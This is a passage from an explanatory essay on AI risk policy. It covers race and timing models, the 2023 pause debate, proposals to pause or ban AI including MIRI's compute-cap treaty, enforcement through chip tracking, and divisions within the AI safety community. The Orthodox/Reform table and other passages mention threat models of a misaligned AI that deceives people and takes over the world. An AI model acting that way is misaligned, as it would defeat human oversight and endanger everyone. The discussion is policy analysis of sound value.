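which is above zero when *p* is below 45%. Building against a rival who also builds brings −10*p* − 1, which is better than −10 when *p* is below 90%. A player should therefore always build below 45%, never build above 90%, and copy the rival in between. Two people who both put the risk at 60% could favour opposite policies because they expect different things of the rival.

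Grace stresses that the payoffs are made up. If destruction meant a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. The upper limit would stay at 90% because, in the game, a second builder adds nothing to the danger. If the rival builds, a player who holds back runs the same risk of destruction and also loses the race. In reality, competition may lead both sides to skimp on safety, and then joining the race could be worse than letting the other side win.

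Grace's more detailed model allows for this. Two developers divide their effort between safety and speed, and each one's safety work also makes the other safer, by half as much. In one version, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and the rival is somewhat more likely to do something bad after winning. The careful developer still does best by putting everything into safety, even though it then has no chance of winning. Its research gets the rival halfway to full safety, and a fairly safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe victory of its own. This result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace says other plausible numbers can change it.

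### The pause debate of 2023

In September 2023, six months after an open letter called for a pause, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to campaign for one. The announcement, *Debate series*, listed eleven participants, including several AI researchers, a pause campaigner and an anonymous researcher at a major AI company. Nora Belrose, one of the optimists who put the risk of extinction at about 1%, made the first argument against campaigning.

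Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, gave two independent reasons against a global pause. He argued that governments were unlikely ever to agree on one that did what its advocates wanted, and that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. It is hard to answer both objections at once, because enforcement strict enough to deter cheating requires a lot of power.

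Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed with the researcher David Manheim that large training runs needed a pause, based on an agreement between countries and international corporations. A temporary pause could buy time to negotiate that agreement. In the comments under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't mean a global one will follow, and asked whether the stop-gap would be worse than no pause at all if no global pause followed.

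A person's p(doom) affects how serious the tyranny objection is. Suppose that enforcing a pause carried a 2% risk of lasting tyranny. For someone who puts the danger from AI at 1%, the pause would not be worthwhile even if it removed that danger completely, but for someone at 50%, it would be worthwhile if it removed a twentieth of the danger. People also disagree about how likely a pause is to lead to tyranny. The forum's *AI Pause Debate* collection includes Jeffrey Heninger's post *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. Grace had argued that similar local rules could spread from country to country without a central authority, as has happened with other technologies.

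A pause could also make progress more sudden. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Pause For Thought*, explains that gradual progress lets people find and fix problems in fairly simple systems before they face powerful ones. If a pause stops companies from training larger models while factories keep making chips, the companies can catch up all at once when it ends. For example, if the supply of AI chips doubled every year, a two-year pause would let the largest training run grow fourfold in a single step. The jump would be smaller if the pause also limited chip production, a measure Grace suggests, or if governments made companies scale up slowly afterwards. But both remedies need more enforcement, which adds to Belrose's worry about power.

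Alexander's summary also includes the argument that if America paused and China didn't, America would resume with a smaller lead. The companies that care most about safety could lose ground in the same way, because they are the most likely to obey a pause. This is a strong objection to a voluntary or national pause, and one reason Bensinger and Manheim wanted an international one. Grace adds that if nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, it matters little whether a careful company or a reckless one switches it on.

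Belrose also expected alignment research to stagnate during a pause. Without new systems to test their ideas on, researchers might accept plausible mistakes as true. This objection is stronger against a ban on all AI research than against a limit on larger models, which would leave people free to study the existing ones. Some dangers may appear only in more capable systems, though. Grace concedes that if only so much delay is achievable, it might be better to save it for later, when researchers have systems closer to the dangerous kind.

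### How much risk must a year's delay remove?

If AI would save lives, delaying it also means more deaths in the meantime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, an early and influential writer on AI risk, points out in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If an aligned superintelligence would end those deaths immediately, a misaligned one would kill everyone, and only people alive now count, then about 0.75% of them would die during a year's delay. The delay would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the probability of disaster by more than about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to below 9.25%.

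The exact threshold is slightly lower, because hurrying saves those people only if the AI turns out to be safe. A year's delay breaks even when

(1 − 0.0075) × (1 − new risk) = 1 − old risk.

To justify a year's wait, the risk has to fall by 0.68 percentage points if it starts at 10%, and by 0.38 points if it starts at 50%. The initial estimate matters mainly because a larger risk leaves more to remove. A year of safety work would have to eliminate about three-quarters of a 1% risk to justify the wait, but less than a hundredth of a 50% risk. If each year of work removed a tenth of the remaining risk, someone who started at 50% should wait 19 years, until the risk was just under 7%, while someone who started at 5% shouldn't wait at all.

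Other assumptions change the threshold much more. The figures below are for a small initial risk.

| Assumptions | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would end all deaths; only people alive now count | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent a third of deaths; only people alive now count | 0.25 points |
| AI would end all deaths; extinction would also prevent 100 future lives for each person alive now | 0.007 points |
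| The same, but each year without AI also carries a 0.1% risk of extinction from other causes | 0.11 points |

Counting a hundred future people for each living person makes the required cut in risk about a hundred times smaller, because extinction would mean the loss of far more lives while the deaths during a year's delay would stay the same. People who expect humanity to settle other planets would consider that ratio modest. On this view, almost any real reduction in risk would justify a delay, unless waiting exposed humanity to another threat that AI could have removed, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Such threats give even someone who cares mainly about future generations a reason not to wait indefinitely.

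Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compared the one-off risk of launching AI with the yearly risk of going without it. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks, since they have less to lose from extinction than humanity does. This can make safety research counterproductive. If new techniques cut the risk from 30% to 10%, a company head who would have refused to launch may now go ahead, exposing humanity to a 10% risk that it would otherwise have avoided for the time being.

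AI might also save lives without being superintelligent. Grace thinks that systems designed for medicine could do a lot against disease and ageing, in which case fewer people would die because of a slowdown in the more dangerous kind. Bostrom accepts this reasoning and says it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without it.

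### What the published models assume

Bostrom, like the first row of the table, counts only people alive now, but he counts their years of life instead of their deaths. He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean an average of about 1,400 more years. Launching gives people more years on average if

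(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

or in other words if the risk of extinction is below 97%. Even Nate Soares's "above 95%" wouldn't clearly rule that out. The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

Hardly anyone proposes to wait forever, so Bostrom then asks how long a delay would be best if safety research steadily lowered the risk. For the same lifespans, his formula gives these waiting times.

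| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | no wait | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

The percentages are shares of the remaining risk, so a 50% risk that falls by 10% in a year becomes 45%. In the 50% row, the wait is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. Waiting reduces the risk very little if progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast.

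One assumption in Bostrom's model makes short delays look deadlier than they would be. To match an average of 40 remaining years of life, the model has 2.5% of people die each year from the start. The real rate is about 0.75%, because many people alive today are young and will die much later. If the risk of catastrophe falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch in his model is when the risk reaches 19%. With a death rate of 0.75%, the same formula puts that threshold at about 6%.

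Bostrom adds that longer waits are worthwhile if people give less weight to distant years or are averse to gambling with their lives, while the prospect of a much better life favors shorter waits. People who are old, ill or poor generally have more reason to hurry than people who are young and comfortable. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then test the actual system. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly towards that capability and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before full use.

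The advice assumes that someone will be able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom admits that nobody controls the timing, and lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, governments might exempt military work, or a temporary pause might become a permanent ban. He is more favourable to a leading company using part of its lead for safety checks, since that pause would end by itself when a rival caught up. But he notes that the leading companies are at most a few months ahead of each other, which leaves little time for the longer pauses that are sometimes best in his models.

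*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also leaves out future generations, which is a bigger limitation. When Bostrom posted the paper online, he explained that he had planned to include them but had left the subject for later work that might never happen. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom still found the paper abhorrent, and in *Full speed ahead* he reads it as mostly a case for rushing. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so he has a personal reason to want a delay.

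In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner deciding how long to run an AI that makes people richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show how extreme that dependence is. Their planner can leave the economy growing at 1.75% a year, or build an AI that takes over the economy and makes it grow at, say, 30%, with some chance that it immediately kills everyone. The coefficient of risk aversion describes how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. At 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. At 1, the highest acceptable risk is 45%. At 1.5, which they consider realistic, it is 0.28%, and at 2 it is about 0.001%. (Their text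 gives the third figure as 0.0028%, but the table beside it has a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) All four results assume the planner values each year about 3% less than the one before.

The limit collapses because of what happens to the value of wealth when the coefficient rises above 1. Up to 1, becoming richer can make people better off without limit, so a large enough fortune can outweigh almost any danger. Above 1, there is a maximum that no amount of wealth can exceed. At 1.5, the value of consuming *C* times the bare minimum for survival is

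2 × (1 − 1/√*C*),

which gets closer and closer to 2. If people are already close to the maximum, even unlimited growth has little to offer them, and it would be foolish to risk their lives for it.

How close people already are to the greatest possible well-being depends on how far above bare survival they live now. The published limits imply that Growiec and Prettner set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum, which puts people at 99.5% of the greatest possible well-being before AI arrives. At 100 times the minimum, the same calculation would give a limit of about 6%. A planner would then still reject the risks that Amodei and Hinton describe, but might accept a risk of 5%, the typical answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The case for a limit well below 1% therefore depends on a doubtful starting point as well as a realistic degree of risk aversion.

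Discounting the future can also lead the planner to accept certain extinction. In another version of the model, AI brings rapid growth followed by extinction at a known date. At 1.5, the planner accepts this if extinction is at least 196 years away, and at 1 if it is at least 42 years away. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. Someone who thinks people's lives matter equally whenever they live would refuse in both cases.

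In Growiec and Prettner's model, AI makes people richer but doesn't help them live longer, whereas the main benefit in Bostrom's is more than a thousand extra years of life. Bostrom's planner is also much less averse to risk, with a coefficient of 0.26 for years of life in the versions that include risk aversion. Jones found that a planner would accept far more risk if AI reduced deaths as well as making people richer. An investor in an AI company and a cancer patient could therefore agree on the probability of catastrophe but have very different reasons to accept the risk.

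Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide whether to slow down. Their careers suggest that these leaders are unusually willing to take risks, and they may feel forced to gamble because their rivals are doing so.

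## What do advocates of slowing or halting AI ask for?

A company head who takes risks with AI only because rivals do might welcome a rule that stopped everyone at once. Campaigners have been drafting such rules since 2023. The mildest would have delayed the largest training runs by six months, and the harshest would destroy every AI model as capable as GPT-4. Any such rule has to specify what must stop, what triggers the stop, how long it lasts, who enforces it and what allows work to resume. Most drafts leave at least one of these unspecified.

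### From a short pause to a conditional ban

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, made the mildest demand. Dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every important developer, and it asked governments to impose one if the companies didn't arrange it quickly. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that companies could continue other research and keep selling the systems they already had.

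Developers and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety rules, strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months is very little time for that, because researchers are far from agreeing on how to align a superintelligence. The signers didn't explain what should happen if the rules weren't ready in time, although "at least" allowed for an extension.

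By 29 March 2023 the letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023). By 3 August 2026 it had 31,810. The companies did not carry out anything like the halt the signers wanted. GPT-4 was the first model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps developers count to measure the size of a training run. By 2025 there were about 30 such models, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its treaty proposal. Nobody can know whether there would have been more without the letter.

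Governments have since come closer to meeting a weaker request in the letter, for oversight of highly capable systems. The European Union's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 those trained with more than 10²⁶, as a reader notes in a comment on MIRI's explanation of its own compute limits. Both laws place duties on developers but allow the training to proceed.

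PauseAI, an international campaign group, adopted the letter's GPT-4 threshold but dropped its time limit. It asks for a pause on training more powerful models until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). The pause would cover any model that has more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is expected by its developers to outperform GPT-4. Every member of the United Nations would sign a treaty, and a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would approve large training runs and new releases. PauseAI accepts that the pause might never end, because alignment may turn out to be impossible.

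The group wants the United States to start on its own, but accepts in *Mitigating pause failures* that a national pause might fail if other countries do not pause. It hoped that governments would agree on a treaty at the series of AI summits that Britain began in 2023, but they haven't. A later version of the proposal, PauseAI (2025), asks for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems and no longer mentions GPT-4 in its main demand.

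Opponents often call people "decels" for signing the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in 2023. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed its single sentence, which states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for stopping, delaying or limiting anything. Someone can consider pandemics a priority without wanting biologists to stop work. Similarly, a signer of this statement might favour a ban, more money for safety research, or a careful company developing advanced AI first. OpenAI continued to train larger models after its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the statement as acknowledging the risk of extinction.

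The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Because the statement requires public support, someone who considers superintelligence perfectly safe could still sign it on the grounds that nobody has asked the public. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, made roughly that argument when he complained that AI companies had chosen this path for everyone else.

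The statement had about 800 signers at its launch, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and, as Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) reports, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Later totals conflict. On 26 July 2026 the statement's own website showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, but eight days later the institute's main website showed 134,015. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' polling found 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% preferred the status quo. This is weak evidence that people would accept the drawbacks of a ban, because agreeing with a sentence in a poll doesn't require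 them to give anything up.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Regulators treat new medicines in much the same way, barring their sale until the maker has shown that they are safe. But medicines have regulators and trials, while the statement names nobody to judge whether scientists have reached a consensus. AI researchers' estimates of the danger differ so widely that a consensus seems far off. The statement also sets no limit on computing power or ability, so a company could keep training larger models and claim that none was yet a superintelligence.

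### Halts that states would enforce

MIRI's policy researchers have written the most detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that other countries would join. Members would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of an existing model could not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

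A training run at the upper limit costs about a million dollars and takes less than a tenth of the computing that GPT-4 did. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been illegal. MIRI set the limit this low because nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need, though it doesn't claim that models of this size are dangerous. It compares the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead. MIRI would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but developers can measure a model's abilities only after training it, when it may be too late.

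People could keep using existing models, and developers could build specialised AI for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and there were strong controls on misuse. One commenter on *New report*, the LessWrong post that announced the treaty, responds to the complaint that it has no exit plan by saying that it creates an international body with the power to change the rules. That body would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could prolong the halt by refusing. Either could also leave the treaty with a year's notice.

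If a government tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could carry out narrow cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. They would have to give their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the project stopped.

Yudkowsky had put the case for force more bluntly in a March 2023 *Time* article headlined "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs and the closure of all large computing clusters, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would track every graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip used to train AI, and lower the limit on computing power as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote,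 others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and fear a war less than a breach of the ban.

Vice covered this under the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. The headline goes too far, because Yudkowsky was asking states to accept a risk of war to avoid an extinction he considers almost certain. Someone who puts the danger at 5% would still have good reason to refuse. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader defended Yudkowsky's article as a call for treaties "with teeth". Another replied that it went considerably further, since it allowed attacks on countries that had signed nothing. The second reader was right, because Yudkowsky's own example is a country outside the agreement. But he was writing about action by states and didn't invite individuals to attack anyone.

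*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, puts the same idea in more careful legal language and opens almost word for word like MIRI's agreement. The main change since 2023, when Yudkowsky wanted to close large clusters, is that MIRI would now let them keep running under inspection.

Stop AI, a protest group founded in Oakland, California, in 2024, makes the most extreme demands. It wants governments to ban AGI permanently, disband the companies that develop general-purpose AI and destroy every existing model at or above GPT-4's level. It would also ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Its members believe that no experiment could prove an AGI will stay safe forever, so they set no conditions for resuming development.

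Stop AI's technical limits are much less careful than MIRI's. The group would begin with a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and eventually limit every neural network to 10¹², a trillionth of what MIRI would allow. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform that many operations in about a thousandth of a second. Stop AI justifies the figure by comparing it with the speed of IBM's Watson computer, but that speed is measured in operations per second, whereas a training cap limits the total number of operations. Such a cap would outlaw nearly all modern AI, including the specialised tools that the group says it wants to allow. Stop AI accepts that a quick phase-out might cause infrastructure to collapse, but considers that better than extinction.

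Stop AI hopes to get 3.5% of Americans to protest peacefully, a figure it takes from research on how non-violent movements overthrow governments. It then hopes to help people in China and Russia hold similar protests. Police have arrested some members for blocking OpenAI's office doors, according to the encyclopedia entry *Stop AI*. No government has adopted the group's programme.

| Demand | What would stop | Trigger | How long | Who enforces it | What allows a restart |
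|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None, starts at once | At least six months | Companies, or governments if companies fail | Shared safety rules with outside audits |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | Training general systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None, starts at once | Until the condition is met, perhaps for ever | A UN-wide treaty and an agency like the IAEA | Guaranteed safety and democratic control |
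| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | None, starts at once | Until both conditions are met | Not stated | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| Scher and colleagues, MIRI, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | The treaty takes effect | Possibly decades | A coalition led by the US and China, with force as a last resort | Proven alignment methods and strong controls on misuse |
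| Yudkowsky in *Time*, March 2023 | All large training runs and clusters | None, starts at once | Indefinitely | States, with airstrikes if necessary | No test set out |
| Stop AI, undated | All general-purpose AI, including existing models | None, starts at once | For ever | Governments, under pressure from mass protest | Nothing |

The order is rough. Today the superintelligence statement would stop less than PauseAI would, because companies could still train anything short of superintelligence.

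Unlike these campaigners, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, would wait for a warning sign. Its *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which countries would pause only when AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. Governments might find that easier to sign, because they would give up little if the danger never came. But the treaty relies on the institutes recognising a dangerous system in time, and MIRI doubts that anyone can.

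### Enforcement by counting chips

PauseAI, MIRI, Yudkowsky and Stop AI all want governments to keep track of the chips that train AI. Advanced chips are easier to track than software, which anyone can copy in secret, because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The most advanced models need thousands of these chips running together.

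Under MIRI's plan, governments would first find the chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to a registered site. Officials would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors at the registered sites would check whether the chips were running an existing model, which is allowed, or training a new one. Scher acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that it is difficult to tell harmless work from dangerous work.

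Sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach the 10²⁴ limit. The time falls in proportion to the number of chips, so 1,000 of them would need

16 × 730 / 1,000 ≈ 12 days.

At the same price per chip, 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million, which any government and many companies could afford. MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find a group of only 16 chips. Missing a warehouse with 1,000 would matter a great deal, while missing a group of 16 would matter little at first because a single forbidden run would take them two years.

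Better algorithms would make the small groups of chips matter too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same control over what people can build, inspectors would have to find groups of 16 chips today, about five after one year, two after two years, and a single chip within three. MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so if the trend held, ordinary home computers would reach the threshold within about five years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress.

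*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, would deal with this by lowering its limits over time, as Yudkowsky would. That works until the limits reach home computers. MIRI would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. It believes only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work, and would monitor them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protections. A halt would probably slow the research anyway, because nobody could legally test new ideas at full scale. But ideas are harder to track than chips, and this part of the plan gives the most support to Belrose's fear that enforcing a pause would require oppressive power. MIRI replies that racing ahead is worse, since it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people.

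A secret project with government backing would be harder to stop than a private one, because a state could hide chips before counting began and threaten anyone who talked. Scher and colleagues think large secret facilities probably don't exist yet, and cite this as a reason to act soon. They concede that leaders might have to choose between the risk that a hidden project succeeds and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

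Inspections would work only if governments allowed them. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that the United States, Israel, China, the European Union, Russia and India are unlikely to trust each other enough to stop, or to let foreign inspectors examine their best hardware and software. Scher and colleagues accept that trust is low, and designed the inspections for that reason. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the United States and China would gain perhaps two years before someone else did.

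Enemies can agree to arms inspections, but reaching an agreement can take years. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. If an AI treaty took as long and the efficiency of algorithms kept tripling each year, developers would need only about one twenty-thousandth as much computing as they do now to reach the same ability.

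MIRI's agreement also has a central weakness. The council that runs it would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so it seems that either could block a ruling against itself. The other would then have to leave the treaty or act alone, and a threat to strike a nuclear power's data centre is much less credible than a threat to strike a smaller country's. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers what might happen without a treaty, including a scenario where countries slow each other down through sabotage. It finds that path unacceptably risky too, but the scenario suggests that rivals might interfere with each other's projects even if they never agreed to stop.

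### Demands in 2026

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. He also wants an immediate pause. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill would direct the federal government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is a co-sponsor. Sanders had not yet released the text, so its limits and penalties were unknown. His ban is stricter than the Future of Life Institute's because he calls it permanent. However, he defines superintelligence as a mind that can operate "independently beyond our control", so a company could argue that a system it did control was exempt.

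Campaigners for a halt disagree about other bills. One bill from earlier in 2026 would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed protections for workers, among other conditions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*, it would also block all exports of AI chips for now, because no other country has the rules it requires. ControlAI, which wants governments to ban superintelligence itself, opposes a purely American freeze. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* calls such a freeze "unilateral disarmament", because Chinese companies such as Alibaba are openly pursuing superintelligence.

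MIRI still supported its full treaty in May 2026 but didn't expect governments to adopt it in one step. It suggested that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by each tracking the chips on its own territory. They would then set up direct lines between senior officials and warn each other before major training runs. Limits on training would come only after the two countries had tested inspections together. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely could support the early steps, which would require little of either country and would also help prevent accidents and cyberattacks.

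## What divided the community outside the AI companies?

Members of the AI risk community have argued for years about how to win political support for a treaty to halt AI. They disagree about whether to address experts or the public, how to treat friends who take jobs at AI companies, and whether a careful company should stop before its rivals do. A few of these arguments ended in public splits, while others continue between people who say they admire each other and would support the same treaty.

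### Orthodox and Reform

Scott Aaronson's *Reform AI Alignment*, published in November 2022, was an early attempt to name the camps. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist spending a year at OpenAI, joked that if AI alignment was a religion, it was now big enough to have denominations. He called Yudkowsky and MIRI "Orthodox", placed himself in a "Reform" branch, and listed eight differences between the two.

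| Subject | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the future | A few engineers | AI together with wars, politics and everything else |
| The public | Outreach has limited value | Winning people over is close to a moral duty |
| Main danger | A misaligned AI that deceives people | At least as much, people who use AI as a weapon |
| Research on existing systems | Of limited interest | One of the few ways to learn which ideas work |
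| Speed of the disaster | Hours or days | Decades, in plain sight |
| A "pivotal act", such as using an aligned AI to stop anyone building a dangerous one | Perhaps necessary | Might cause the disaster |
| Mainstream science | Too slow to help | An essential ally |
| Intelligence alone | Enough to take over the world | Not enough without electricity, machines and probably human allies |

Daniel Kokotajlo defended the Orthodox side in the comments. He called the first four rows lopsided but basically right, and the last four unfair. He wrote that even Yudkowsky had often talked about a rise to power taking as long as six months. The Orthodox also feared that a pivotal act might backfire, but they expected that someone would build a misaligned AI if nobody attempted a pivotal act.

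One reader who took the list as a quiz sided with Reform on five points, Orthodox on two and neither on one. Another objected that many people who don't expect doom are still wary of public advocacy, so the list splits people who belong in the same group. A critic in *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment* thought the labels would only encourage "tribal warfare".

Aaronson's description of attitudes to public outreach went out of date within months, when Yudkowsky made his case in *Time*. The people Aaronson had described as doubtful about outreach became some of the most visible campaigners.

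Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* divides the field by its origins. One branch began with Yudkowsky and developed through LessWrong, and the other began with effective altruism and developed through Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. These origins help explain who knows whom and who funds what, but they are a poor guide to anyone's opinions. Justen stresses how much people in AI safety disagree.

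### Taking the case to the public

In *robo's Shortform*, the LessWrong user robo (2024) complained that people who worried about AI had tried for a decade to stop others from building dangerous systems by researching how to build AI. According to robo, they considered it "gauche" to ask governments for a ban, and they weren't ready when the public turned out to be fairly receptive to regulation. robo wanted them to start planning for a time when 40% of people realised that AI could take over, perhaps because another 1% of the population was losing its job every month.

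Advocates of a slowdown also complained that other effective altruists treated them as fringe or radical. Some of those who kept quiet feared ridicule, or thought that a loud campaign would lose them the trust of officials and company researchers. Others doubted that anyone could steer an angry public towards a well-designed policy. They also had reason to worry about polarisation, since when one political party adopts a cause, the other can come to oppose it.

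Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, chose to campaign publicly. She led the first PauseAI protest in the United States in 2023 and founded PauseAI US. In the Effective Altruism Forum's pause debate that year, she argued that public advocacy complemented private lobbying and had been neglected.

Kokotajlo made a good argument for the quieter approach in his reply to Aaronson. Most people support vaccines without understanding the science because they trust the experts, so he thought it was important to convince the experts about AI and let the public follow. He also believed that people would be furious if they understood what AI companies were doing, but that they would find out too late and could influence a laboratory only slowly. The vaccine example has since become less reassuring, because many people stopped trusting the experts on Covid vaccines once the subject became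 partisan. The same could happen with AI whether or not anyone campaigns.

In a discussion under *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, named after an AI researcher, one participant agreed that public advocacy carries risks but objected to exaggerated scenarios of campaigns going wrong. Such stories are easy to invent, and one in which the campaigners succeeded and the quiet researchers failed would support advocacy equally well.

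The mainstream of effective altruism has moved towards Elmore on this question. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, from 80,000 Hours, an organisation best known for career advice, asks ordinary people to talk to their friends and relatives about it. It argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but don't yet consider the issue very important. If they did, it says, politicians would fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. 80,000 Hours estimates that the public as a whole could probably have more influence than the AI companies.

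That estimate depends on voters making their concern about AI a priority. A voter who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may still choose a candidate because of taxes or immigration, and a politician has little reason to act until AI affects how people vote.

### Open breaks

Elmore's campaign also targets individuals. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an episode of Liron Shapira's podcast about AI risk, she calls Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining Anthropic and says that nobody who works there can be serious about safety. Her other targets include Coefficient Giving and Zvi Mowshowitz. Shapira, himself a member of PauseAI US, asks whether she is alienating allies for little benefit.

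Shaming might work on someone who is choosing between two jobs and cares what friends will think. It is less likely to work on someone who has already joined a company and believes the work reduces the danger, because that person has a reason to stop listening. It could also make the remaining staff less worried on average, if the people most sensitive to the criticism leave.

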